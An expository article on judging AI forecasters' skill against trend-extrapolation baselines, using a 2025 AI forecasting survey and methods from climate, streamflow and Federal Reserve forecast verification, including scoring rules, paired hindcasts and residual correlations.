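# Evaluating AI forecasters' skill beyond the extrapolation of shared trends

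## What a forecasting record can and cannot show

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) predict how capable, widely used or profitable AI systems will be by a given date. Readers usually judge them by how close their past forecasts came to the outcome. But for years the best scores on most AI tests, the computing power behind them and the revenue of the companies that build the systems rose together, so anyone who extended this shared trend now looks accurate. A run of close forecasts may therefore reflect knowledge of the field, or only the knowledge that these measures had been rising.

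In the last days of 2024, two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Ben, predict the best score any AI system will reach by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark consisting of a fixed set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Both are told that the current best score is 55%. Anna knows little about AI. She extends the trend in earlier scores, two points a month, and predicts 79%. Ben ignores the trend and considers what he knows about AI. OpenAI has just announced a model, o3, with a reported score of 71.7%, but it is not yet available to the public. He also expects progress to slow as the easy problems run out, and he predicts 83%. The actual best score was 80.9%, so both miss by about two points, and their accuracy barely distinguishes them.

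A year later Anna adds another 24 points and gets 104.9%, which is impossible. She can cap her forecast at 100%, but her method gives no basis for going lower. Ben looks at which problems remain unsolved. In runs by the research institute Epoch AI, models have together solved 87% of the benchmark's problems, and he guesses 88%. If the best score settles in the high eighties, Anna's error will be several times Ben's, and a reader could not have foreseen this from their 2025 results.

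The outcome in this example comes from a real survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Value at the time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = a strong human reference solution) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
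| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, says the forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. That is a fair summary of how close the forecasts came, but it doesn't show how many of the 421 respondents were like Anna.

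### Accuracy, skill and baselines

Meteorologists have long distinguished accuracy from skill. The World Meteorological Organization's guide *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* defines accuracy as the level of agreement between the forecast and the truth. Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally one that takes no expertise to make. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but shows no skill, since anyone who knew the season could have made it.

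Two reference forecasts, or baselines, matter most for AI. The no-change forecast, which meteorologists call persistence, assumes that the latest known value will still hold. For OSWorld it would have been 24.5%, wrong by 48 points, while the survey's median was wrong by about 13. The trend forecast starts from the latest known value and extends the past rate of change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes the best models' past gain of 0.55 units a year on its capability scale and extends it for three more years, which adds 1.65 units and brings the score to about 4.4 by October 2028. The paper calls this forecast naive and warns that it could fail if the forces behind the trend change.

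Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports general agreement that the baseline for measuring skill should be the most accurate naive method. For a quantity that has climbed steadily for years, that will usually be the trend forecast, so beating a forecast of no change is weak evidence of skill.

An expert who sees no reason for a trend to change should still predict that it will continue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, noted when she made her forecasts for 2026 that the leading score on Epoch AI's index of general capability was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly what another year of growth at that rate would produce. But this makes her forecast the same as Anna's, so we can't use that question to find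 out what else she knows.

### Initial state and external drivers

Unlike Anna, Ben had information about the initial state, which is the actual condition of AI on the day of the forecast. The term comes from weather and climate science, where it covers things like ocean temperatures, as opposed to external drivers such as greenhouse gases.

In AI, the initial state includes the current best benchmark scores, which can be hard to establish. The survey's organizers told respondents that the best Cybench result was 35%, but Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) later acknowledged in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The initial state also includes current revenue, and the survey's figure of $4.7bn relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024 that was four months out of date. Benchmark ceilings matter too. Epoch AI estimates that RE-Bench scores cannot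 exceed about 1.8, yet some respondents forecast higher scores, apparently without having considered the limit.

Unreleased models are the part of the initial state that outsiders know least about, and o3 shows how much they can matter. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%. Among people who had answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the 24% already reached in 2024. It was about 30 points below the final outcome, whereas the median among later respondents was about 10 points above it. The two groups were different people, which could explain some of the gap, but the news probably explains most of it. Cotra had entered her forecasts about a week before the announcement, and FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which she did not guess too high.

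The external drivers of the trend are computing power ("compute"), spending, and algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same compute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, puts the growth of training compute for leading models at roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Someone who extends the trend without understanding its drivers still benefits from them while they hold steady, but someone who understands them can also say why the trend should last and what would break it. The drivers are not entirely separate from the current state, since this year's revenue is part of that state and also pays for next year's compute.

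### The forms of a forecast and how to score them

A forecast of AI progress is a probability that some event will happen, a number with an interval around it, or a date.

The most common measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium during 2025. The median answer was 60% and the rating rose, so the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Someone who answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

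The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the same 60% scores −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The two scores differ on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gave 1% to an event that then occurred has a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 4.6. If she had given it 0.1%, her Brier score would rise only to 1.00, but her logarithmic score would rise to 6.9. The logarithmic score has no upper limit.

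A number with an interval roughly describes a probability distribution. Cotra's forecast for the three companies' annualized revenue in December 2026 had a median of $110bn, with a 20% chance of less than $60bn and a 20% chance of more than $300bn. A simple check is whether intervals contain the outcome as often as they should. In the 2025 survey, 87% of the 80% intervals for SWE-bench Verified contained the outcome, but only 58% of those for revenue did. Each percentage counts people forecasting the same outcome, so one surprising year for revenue can make many of them miss at once.

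The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the entire distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, y is the outcome, and the second term is 1 once x has reached y and 0 before that. It amounts to asking "will the result be x or less?" for every possible x and adding up the Brier scores.

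Suppose a forecaster had given OSWorld an even chance of ending 2025 at 50% or at 70%. The outcome was 72.6%, so her cumulative probability F should be zero below that value. It is one half between 50 and 70, which adds a penalty of 0.5² × 20 = 5, and 1 between 70 and 72.6, which adds another 2.6. Her CRPS is therefore 7.6 points. A single-number prediction of 60% scores 12.6, because its CRPS is the size of the miss. If the result had been 60%, the single-number prediction would have scored 0 and hers 5.

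Recorded outcomes can also change. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error. The benchmark's tasks had also changed during the year.

Forecasts of dates can be scored the same way, with deadlines in place of values. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 50% by 2027, 80% by 2028 and 100% by 2029. If it arrives during 2027, the yearly Brier scores are 0.04, 0.25, 0.04 and 0, totaling 0.33. Until the milestone arrives, a scorer can grade only the deadlines that have passed, so nobody has a complete record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people). Sarma and colleagues add that good calibration (events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) on short, well-specified questions need not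 carry over to long, vague ones.

### Why the score must be proper

All three scores are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. If she believes 60% and says 60%, her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she says 100%, it worsens to 0.40. If the score used the absolute error instead of the squared error, she would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a rule that checks only whether the forecaster was on the right side of 50%. This rule is proper, because honest reporting never worsens the expected score, but not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% earn the same score.

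Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an evaluator should choose the score for a reason, preferably before seeing the results. When the forecasting platform Metaculus reviewed its AI questions, its two ways of combining users' forecasts did about equally well on the CRPS for numerical questions. The simpler one did better on the logarithmic score, because the other pushes forecasts towards the extremes and some of them were already overconfident.

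A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting their honest beliefs, whatever those beliefs rest on, so it rewards Anna for reporting the trend line she sincerely believes in. It also doesn't adjust for how hard the questions were. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the Metaculus community had an average Brier score of 0.207, which critics called close to chance. Metaculus replied that a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a worse score than that on any question whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. The reply is sound, but it is also a reason not to read much into a raw score. Metaculus did compare its forecasts with two baselines. One always assigns 50%, which scores 0.25, and the other, used for numerical questions, spreads probability evenly over the permitted range. Both represent a forecaster who knows nothing, and Anna would easily beat the second on any quantity that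 kept to its trend.

### What to ask of a record

The easiest test for a forecaster is to beat a forecast of no change. The 2025 median forecast did so on every row of the table above, as would almost anyone who expected some progress. The margin depends on the starting value, however. On SWE-bench Verified, the median missed by 7 points. A no-change forecast misses by 26 points if it starts from 55%, but by only 9 if it starts from o3's 71.7%, which the organizers did not count because it allowed five attempts per problem.

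The next question is whether the forecaster beat the trend. Many respondents explained their revenue forecasts by citing growth of two to three times a year. Tripling the starting revenue of $4.7bn gives a trend forecast of $14.1bn. The median forecast, $16bn, was only slightly closer to the outcome of $30.4bn. Later sections explain how to draw the trend fairly and how to turn such comparisons into skill scores.

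The last question is whether the forecaster foresaw departures from the trend, meaning gaps between the outcome and the trend forecast. On revenue the gap was $16.3bn, and the median forecast captured $1.9bn of it. Anna's record will never show whether she can foresee such gaps, however long it grows, because she only forecasts the trend. Ben's record might, but his forecast was four points above the trend in a year when the outcome was two points above it, and on a single benchmark that could easily be luck.

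## External drivers and initial state in weather, climate and economic forecasting

Climate scientists face the same difficulty as anyone comparing Anna with Ben. The world has warmed for decades, so a climate model that responds sensibly to greenhouse gases will forecast global temperature well even if its simulated ocean starts out nothing like the real one. Unlike judges of AI forecasters, though, climate scientists can simulate the same decade many times, changing one factor at a time.

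### Lorenz's two kinds of predictability

Lorenz (1975) distinguished two kinds of climate prediction in *Climatic Predictability*. A prediction of the first kind forecasts how the climate will develop from its present state, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. A prediction of the second kind estimates how the climate's long-run statistics would differ under other external conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It does not predict the order in which warm and cold years will come.

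Lorenz pointed out that an estimate of how the climate would respond to a doubling of carbon dioxide becomes a forecast of actual events only if someone also predicts that the concentration will double. Similarly, a claim that AI will reach some level of capability if compute keeps growing fivefold a year becomes a forecast only if someone also predicts that compute will keep growing at that rate.

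Forecasts from the initial state eventually fail because small errors grow. Lorenz estimated that disturbances too small to observe would produce temperature errors of about one degree within about a day, and that these errors would double every three days. At that rate, one degree would become ten in ten days, but the growth slows as the errors become large, and in the end the forecast is no better than a guess. He put the absolute limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

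A season can still be partly predictable because some parts of the climate change slowly. Lorenz's main example was sea surface temperature. If the sea is unusually warm now, it will probably still be warm in a few months. A forecaster can use this persistence forecast for the ocean to improve a weather forecast, by predicting the average weather that goes with a warm sea instead of the long-term average.

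Lorenz also found that the two kinds of predictability interfere with each other. The longer an unusual state lasts, the less a given year or decade resembles the long-run climate, and the more data a researcher needs to measure the effect of a driver. An analyst with three years of AI benchmark results has a similar problem, because a period of fast progress could come from steady growth in compute or from a single new training method whose effect will soon wear off.

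### Seasons, decades and centuries

The relative importance of the initial state and external drivers depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Suppose greenhouse gases warm a patch of ocean by 0.02°C a year. The patch starts 0.2°C colder than its trend, and half of the remaining gap closes each year. After one year, the gap is 0.1°C and the warming has added 0.02°C. After three years, the gap is 0.025°C and the warming has added 0.06°C. After ten years, the gap has almost closed and the warming has added 0.2°C.

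van Oldenborgh, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2012), in *Decadal prediction skill in a multi-model ensemble*, describe real forecasts in the same terms. Over a season, natural swings are larger than the warming trend, so most skill comes from the initial state. Over a century, the main influence is the path of the drivers, chiefly emissions of greenhouse gases and aerosols. A decade depends on both.

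One study examined ten-year hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods, started every five years from 1960 to 2005. For global temperature six to nine years ahead, the correlation between hindcasts and observations was 0.97. A separate group of models with no information about the ocean's starting state also reached 0.97. The initial state helped in the first year, when the typical error was about 0.05°C with it and 0.07°C without it. After that, the initialized hindcasts showed little skill at predicting movements around the trend, partly because they left out later volcanic eruptions, which no real forecaster could have foreseen, and partly because El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, is hard to predict that far ahead.

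Like Anna's record, the correlation of 0.97 in this climate example is not strong evidence of skill. The two groups contained different models, which could explain some of the difference in their errors.

### Paired hindcasts

A better design runs the same model with and without an estimate of the actual initial state. Yeager, Danabasoglu and colleagues (2018) did this with the Community Earth System Model (CESM) in *Predicting Near-Term Changes in the Earth System*. They started hindcasts on 1 November of every year from 1954 to 2015, using an estimate of the actual ocean and sea ice on that date, and ran each for about ten years. For each start date they made 40 runs that differed only by tiny rounding errors in the atmosphere, for a total of 2,480 runs. They compared these with 40 uninitialized runs of the same model with the same greenhouse gases, aerosols and other drivers.

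Averaging 40 runs cancels most of the random weather. The uninitialized average retains the response to the external drivers, and the initialized average also retains the influence of the starting ocean. The difference between the two averages' correlations with observations measures the value of knowing the initial state.

Yeager and colleagues also used a persistence forecast as a baseline. They found that much of the improvement over persistence came from the external drivers, so the uninitialized runs were the harder baseline to beat.

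The benefit of initialization varied by region. In the Indian Ocean and the tropical western Pacific, the initialized hindcasts of sea-surface temperature were very accurate but no better than the uninitialized ones. In the North Atlantic south of Greenland and Iceland, initialization raised the correlation for upper-ocean heat by more than 0.4, even five to nine years ahead. In parts of the Pacific and the Southern Ocean, it made the hindcasts worse. Yeager and colleagues suspect this happened because the initial state they imposed did not fit the model's physics.

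The largest contrast was in summer rainfall in the West African Sahel, where the correlation for averages over the third to seventh years was 0.78 with initialization and 0.11 without it. But persistence did almost as well as the initialized runs, so a forecaster who knew how wet recent years had been could have got most of the benefit. In the smaller set of hindcasts that van Oldenborgh and colleagues studied, skill for Sahel rain was weak, and uninitialized models that included volcanic eruptions did about as well. The CESM result is stronger evidence that the initial state matters because it uses more runs and a matched comparison, though it comes from one model.

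Initialization can also improve a score without making the model better at predicting fluctuations. If a model warms too slowly, restarting it from the observed ocean reduces its errors by bringing it back near the real trend line. Yeager and colleagues checked for this by removing the linear trend and repeating the comparison. Almost all the regions where initialization had improved the ocean-heat hindcasts still showed the improvement. The next section describes a stricter test, which removes the response to the drivers from both hindcasts and observations.

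### Exchanging the drivers of two decades

Paired hindcasts show the effect of lacking the right initial state. Corti, Palmer and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Initial Conditions versus External Forcing in Decadal Climate Predictions*, also tested the effect of using the wrong drivers. In their SWAP experiments, four climate models each made four ten-year hindcasts. One started from the conditions of 1965 and used the greenhouse gases and other drivers of the following decade. Another did the same for 1995. The other two swapped the drivers, so that the hindcast starting from 1965 conditions used the 1995 drivers and vice versa.

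The correct 1965 run can then serve as a reference for both hybrids. The hybrid with the right ocean and the wrong drivers starts close to the reference and drifts away, while the one with the right drivers and the wrong ocean starts far off and moves closer. Corti and colleagues define the crossover time as when the wrong ocean and the wrong drivers contribute equally to the error. Knowing the initial state helps a forecaster more before that time, and knowing the drivers helps more after it.

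The first year showed how much the initial state can affect a forecast. A La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, was cooling the tropical Pacific in late 1995 and 1996. All four models did well in that year when they started from the right conditions, even with the drivers of the wrong decade. The drivers alone wrongly warmed the same waters in three of the models and had almost no effect in the fourth.

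| Quantity | How long the initial state dominated |
|---|---|
| Sea-surface temperature, worldwide | about 1 year |
| Arctic sea ice extent | 2–3 years on average, 4 in one model |
| Atlantic overturning circulation at 45°N | 4–8 years, depending on the model |
| Heat in the top 700 meters of the tropical Atlantic | about 5 years, up to 9 in one model, with no clear effect in another |

The overturning circulation carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water at depth. This circulation and the heat far below the surface both change slowly, so the starting conditions matter for longer when forecasting them than when forecasting the surface.

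These durations are rough. Corti and colleagues used only two start dates and three or five runs per hindcast, and several of the crossover times are uncertain by years. They also measured crossover times against the models' own correct runs, so the results show how much each source of information matters inside a model, which may differ from how much it matters in the real ocean.

### Why the start date matters

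Christensen, Berner and Yeager (2020), in *The Value of Initialization on Decadal Timescales*, used the 62 start dates of the CESM hindcasts to test whether the initial state is equally informative in every year. If it were, two start dates would be enough. They added the same recent warming trend to all 62, so that differences between start dates could not come from differences in the trend.

Their measure is relative entropy, which grows as a forecast distribution moves away from a baseline distribution. For a single quantity with bell-shaped distributions it is

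R = ½ [(m₁ − m₀)²/s₀² + ln(s₀²/s₁²) + s₁²/s₀² − 1]

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast, and m₀ and s₀ are those of the baseline. If the two distributions are identical, R is zero. Suppose a forecast's mean lies one baseline standard deviation above the baseline's and its spread is half as wide. Then R is 0.82, of which 0.50 comes from the shifted mean and 0.32 from the narrower spread.

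The initial state provided information about upper-ocean heat for an average of 2.4 years in the tropical Pacific and about 7 years in several other regions. For the North Atlantic, extrapolating beyond the ten-year runs gave an estimate of more than 15 years. Within most regions, the duration varied between hindcast start dates with a standard deviation of two to three years, and the ranking of regions by predictability also changed with the start year.

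Part of the explanation is that the North Atlantic alternates between warm and cold periods in a cycle of roughly 70 years. When the ocean is at a warm or cold extreme, a forecaster can expect it to move back towards its average. When it is near the average, the forecaster usually has less information about how it will change. For some start dates around 1970 and 1995, however, the upper ocean was near its average, yet the hindcasts became more informative at longer lead times. Deep water formed in earlier years was already changing the circulation, and the effect reached the upper ocean later.

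Christensen and colleagues put the crossover at 8 to 12 years, depending on the region, far later than the one year that Corti and colleagues found for sea-surface temperature, but the two studies measured different things. Christensen and colleagues studied heat in the top 295 meters of the ocean, which changes more slowly than surface temperature. Their metric, relative entropy, also rises when the forecast spread narrows, and the drivers do not affect that spread. When they looked only at the average forecast, the crossover came after about six or seven years. Their results also come from a single model predicting its own behavior, so the exact durations may not hold elsewhere.

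### Right snow, wrong weather

River flow forecasters have a similar problem over months. The initial state is the water already in the snow and soil, and the external driver is future weather. Wood and Lettenmaier (2008), in *An ensemble approach for attribution of hydrologic prediction uncertainty*, separated the effects of the two by running a river model with perfect information about one and none about the other.

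They first started the model with the correct snow and soil moisture for a given date and ran it forward with the weather of each year from 1979 to 1999 in turn, a standard method called ensemble streamflow prediction. They then did the reverse, using the correct future weather but starting the model with the snow and soil moisture from the same calendar date in each of those years. Their baseline was the range of flows across all the years, which assumes no knowledge of the starting conditions or the future weather.

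h(s, m) is the flow that the model produces from the initial state of year s and the weather of year m. The error of the standard method is the average of (h(s, m) − h(s, s))² over all combinations of years. The reversed method uses (h(s, m) − h(m, m))². Dividing each error by the baseline's error gives a ratio that is zero for a perfect forecast and one for a forecast as accurate as the baseline.

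Suppose flow is the sum of snowmelt and rain, the two are unrelated, and snowmelt accounts for 90% of the year-to-year variation. Knowing the snow lowers the ratio to 0.1, while knowing the rain lowers it only to 0.9. In a real basin the two interact, and the ratio can exceed one, because combining one year's snow with another year's weather can produce flows more extreme than any in the record.

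Wood and Lettenmaier applied the method to two river basins in the western United States. Above Shasta Reservoir in northern California, there is little snow or soil moisture in late October, after the dry summer. Hindcasts starting then were hardly better than the baseline when given the correct initial state, but almost perfect when given the correct weather. For hindcasts running from the wet season into the dry season, the correct initial state helped more than the correct weather, and it was useful for up to five months. On the upper Rio Grande in Colorado, knowing the initial state in late October helped for up to four months, because summer rain leaves soil moisture that feeds the river in winter.

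The authors call the reversed method "patently artificial", since no forecaster knows the future weather. Real forecasters also have some idea of how much snow there is, so a random draw from 21 years overstates their uncertainty. The standard method understates it by treating the initial state as known exactly. *A Variational Ensemble Streamflow Prediction Assessment Approach for Quantifying Streamflow Forecast Skill* extends the design to 424 watersheds across the United States and to levels of partial knowledge between these extremes.

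### The Federal Reserve and the current quarter

Economic forecasters don't know their initial state exactly either. Official figures for a quarter's output appear only after the quarter has ended, so a forecast for next year starts from an estimate of the economy's current state. The staff of the US Federal Reserve prepare the Greenbook forecasts, and economists have asked whether the staff's record reflects better knowledge of the present or a better understanding of how the economy will change.

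Romer and Romer, in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts with commercial ones. They concluded that the Federal Reserve had considerable information that commercial forecasters lacked. In data for 1970 to 1991, the staff's forecasts were better for both inflation and output.

The advantage shrank in the next decade. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that from 1992 to 2001 the staff were more accurate than commercial forecasters only for inflation, and only at very short horizons. Both groups also did much worse against naive benchmark models than before, possibly because the economy was steadier, which left less to predict beyond the benchmark.

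A lead only at the shortest horizons suggests that the staff know more than others about current conditions but not about what comes next. It doesn't prove this, since they might also understand economic forces that act quickly. A more direct test would start a simple statistical model from the staff's own estimate for the current quarter and have it project later quarters. If the staff still forecast those later quarters more accurately than the model, their advantage would have to include more than a good starting point. The test would need separate results for inflation and output, because the two differed so much in the 1990s.

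Romer and Romer also found that commercial forecasters changed their forecasts after the Federal Reserve acted on interest rates, because its actions revealed some of what it knew. A fair comparison therefore has to use forecasts made at the same time. The same applies to forecasts about AI, because a company's announcement can immediately improve every outsider's knowledge of the initial state.

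### What carries over to AI

The SWAP design has no direct equivalent for AI because nobody can rerun 2025 with the compute of 2015. The closest thing so far is o3's announcement during the 2025 survey, which changed what respondents knew about the initial state while the external drivers stayed the same. But different people answered before and after the announcement. A cleaner test would randomly assign forecasters to see either the latest results or those from six months earlier. The difference between the two groups' errors would measure how much current information improves forecasts.

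Drivers are harder to test this way. An organizer could ask for one forecast that assumes compute doubles in a year and another that assumes it grows fivefold, which is close to Lorenz's carbon dioxide question. But at most one of those conditions will come true, so at least one of the forecasts can never be scored.

AI forecasting also has no agreed model of what the drivers do. Climate scientists can calculate a response to greenhouse gases from physics, but the four models in the SWAP experiments still disagreed by a factor of two on how long the initial state dominates the overturning circulation. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues judge that the rise in greenhouse gases can be well predicted a decade ahead, whereas growth in AI compute depends on how much companies decide to invest.

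A trend forecast usually takes the place of an uninitialized run. An uninitialized climate run contains no information about the present, but a trend forecast starts from the latest known value, so it already includes the publicly known part of the initial state. To beat it, a forecaster must know something about the present that the latest published score doesn't show, or anticipate a change in the rate of progress. Her forecasting score doesn't distinguish between the two, though a lead that fades quickly at longer horizons would suggest that she knew more about the present.

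In AI forecasting, too, the value of knowing the initial state depends on the start date. Knowing about an unreleased model was extremely useful in December 2024, much as knowing about the deep Atlantic helped in some years when the upper ocean looked ordinary. In a quieter month, the same inside knowledge might have been of very little use. Christensen and colleagues could average out such differences over 62 start dates, while the answers in the 2025 survey all came from a period of less than two months.

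## Testing what is left once the shared trend is removed

Some climate scientists remove the drivers' effect from both the forecasts and the observations, then correlate what is left. They do this because two series with trends can correlate closely even when they are unrelated.

### Why unrelated series can correlate

Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of marriages fell, and so did the death rate. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) found a correlation of 0.95 between the two. By the usual significance test, the odds against such a correlation arising by chance were many millions to one, even though nobody thinks church weddings raise the death rate.

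The usual test assumes that each year's value is independent of the previous year's. Both of Yule's series drifted down for decades, so 46 years of data contained much less evidence than 46 independent observations would. To explain the effect, he imagined two long waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. The waves are uncorrelated over a full cycle, but over a short stretch each is almost a straight line, so their correlation is usually close to 1 or −1. AI benchmark scores that cover only a few years can be strongly correlated for the same reason.

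A steady trend has the same effect. If two series rise in a straight line with unrelated noise around it, and the trend accounts for 95% of the variation in each, their correlation will be about 0.95.

Two unrelated series can appear related even without a steady trend. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. With 50 values in each series, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time found a "significant" relationship 76% of the time. When they used the changes from one value to the next instead of the levels, it found one 8% of the time. They also cite a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, whose two explanatory variables accounted for 99% of the variation in the level of consumption but essentially none of the variation in its changes.

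Chance correlations shrink towards zero as the sample grows if the observations are independent, but not if the series are random walks. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) reports that the variance of the correlation between two independent walks settles at about 0.241, a standard deviation of 0.49, as the series get longer. Using ranks instead of values lowers the standard deviation only to 0.47. With 2,000 observations, the usual test treats any rank correlation above 0.044 as significant, so it will nearly always find a relationship between two unrelated walks.

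Comparing how strongly the forecaster and the baseline each correlate with the outcomes makes skill beyond the shared trend hard to detect when the baseline's correlation is already high. If it is 0.95, even a perfect forecaster can improve on it by only 0.05. With a few dozen data points, a gap that small is hard to distinguish from luck.

### Correlating the residuals

A more direct approach is to test whether initialized hindcasts predict anything that uninitialized runs miss. *How skilful are decadal predictions?* (Smith, Eade and colleagues, 2018) proposes such a test and applies it to 71 initialized runs from several climate models, with start dates every year from 1960.

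For each start date, let o be the observed temperature, f the average of the initialized hindcasts and u the average of the uninitialized runs, each measured from its own long-term average. Two linear regressions estimate how much of o and f the uninitialized average can explain, and the test keeps the rest:

o′ = o − b₁u

f′ = f − b₂u

where b₁ and b₂ are the regression slopes. The result of the test is the correlation between the residuals o′ and f′, which statisticians call a partial correlation. If r(o,f) is the correlation between o and f, and so on, it equals

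r′ = [r(o,f) − r(o,u) r(f,u)] / √[(1 − r(o,u)²)(1 − r(f,u)²)]

The team's main example was summer temperature in the North Atlantic south of Greenland and Iceland, averaged over the second to ninth years of each hindcast. In the final results, the correlation with observations was 0.98 for the initialized hindcasts and 0.95 for the uninitialized runs, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.29). But from the late 1960s to the early 1990s, both the observations and the initialized hindcasts were cooler than the uninitialized runs, and in other periods both were warmer. The residuals had a correlation of 0.69 (p = 0.05).

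Squaring the correlations helps to explain how they can differ so little when there is still strong agreement after the shared trend is removed. A correlation of 0.95 means that the uninitialized runs account for about 90% of the variation in observed temperature. The initialized hindcasts account for 96%, so they must supply at least 6 of the remaining 10 percentage points. That implies a residual correlation of about 0.77, which a correction for bias brings close to the published 0.69.

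The bias arises because the average of a limited number of uninitialized runs still contains some random weather. If this makes u too warm in one year, both residuals will be too cold that year and will seem to agree. To measure the effect, the team split the uninitialized runs into two independent halves, using one to calculate the residuals of the observations and the other for the hindcasts. Random errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they cannot create agreement. The team compared the resulting correlation with the ordinary one and found a bias of roughly 10%, which they then removed from the correlation based on all the runs.

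The test also has to allow for autocorrelation, the resemblance between values close together in time, because successive eight-year averages share seven of their eight years. The team therefore resampled the data in blocks of five consecutive start dates instead of one date at a time. They also resampled the model runs, recalculated the correlation 1,000 times and used the spread of the results to judge significance. Blocks this short probably preserve only part of the dependence between eight-year averages, so the borderline p-value of 0.05 may be too low. In their preliminary results, Smith and colleagues had reported a residual correlation of 0.73 with a p-value of 0.007.

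The residual correlation can also be high when the residuals make up very little of the total variation. The team therefore estimated the share of the predicted signal that comes from initialization by multiplying r′ by the standard deviation of o′, then dividing by r(o,f) times the standard deviation of o. In the North Atlantic example, this share is about 0.69 × 0.31 / 0.98, or 22%.

### What else the residuals can contain

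The residuals can reflect more than knowledge of the initial state, because initialization can also correct a model's response to the drivers. For example, if a model underestimates how much volcanic eruptions cool the ocean, starting it from the actual, cooler ocean will raise the residual correlation by supplying volcanic cooling that the uninitialized runs missed.

Smith and colleagues suspected that this was common. Their skill maps looked almost the same for initialized and uninitialized runs, and initialization helped mainly where the uninitialized runs already had some skill. This pattern is not conclusive, because natural fluctuations may be easier to predict in the same regions.

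Sospedra-Alfonso, Merryfield and colleagues (2021), in *Decadal climate predictions with the Canadian Earth System Model version 5 (CanESM5)*, split the predictable signal in a hindcast into an uninitialized and an initialized component. They ran 40 hindcasts from the end of each year from 1960 to 2019 and compared them with 40 uninitialized runs of the same model. The uninitialized component is the part of the hindcast's response to external drivers that is proportional to the response in the uninitialized runs. The initialized component is the rest of the predictable signal, which includes both the natural fluctuations that the model predicts from the starting ocean and any change that initialization makes to the response to the drivers.

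With many runs, the correlation between hindcasts and observations splits into two parts:

r(o,f) = r(o,u) r(f,u) + [r(o,f) − r(o,u) r(f,u)]

The first term is the contribution of the uninitialized component, and the bracket is the contribution of the initialized one. The bracket is also the numerator of the residual formula. The residual test scales it up to measure how well the remainders agree, while this split leaves it unscaled to measure how much it adds to the total. If the initialized and uninitialized averages in the North Atlantic example had a correlation of 0.97 with each other, the uninitialized component would contribute 0.92 of the total 0.98, and the initialized one would contribute 0.06.

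The CanESM5 hindcasts of summer rainfall in the Sahel two to five years ahead reached a correlation of about 0.7. Initialization contributed almost nothing to this, although it had helped greatly in the CESM hindcasts. Sospedra-Alfonso and colleagues suggest that, in models where initialization appears to help, part of the gain may come from a better response to the drivers.

In the western part of the North Atlantic south of Greenland, initializing the CanESM5 hindcasts with ocean data that contained false trends made them worse. For winter sea-surface temperature in the second year, the initialized hindcasts had a correlation of −0.6 with observations, compared with 0.42 for the uninitialized runs. A forecaster who relies on a false rumor about an unreleased AI model could likewise do worse than one who hadn't heard it.

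### Why a straight line is not enough

Yeager and colleagues removed a linear trend, which is simpler and doesn't require uninitialized runs, but the drivers don't change the climate at a constant rate. A volcanic eruption cools it for a few years, and the effect of air pollution has changed over the decades. Subtracting a linear trend leaves these variations in both the hindcasts and the observations, so skill that comes only from a model's response to eruptions could be mistaken for skill that comes from information about the state of the ocean.

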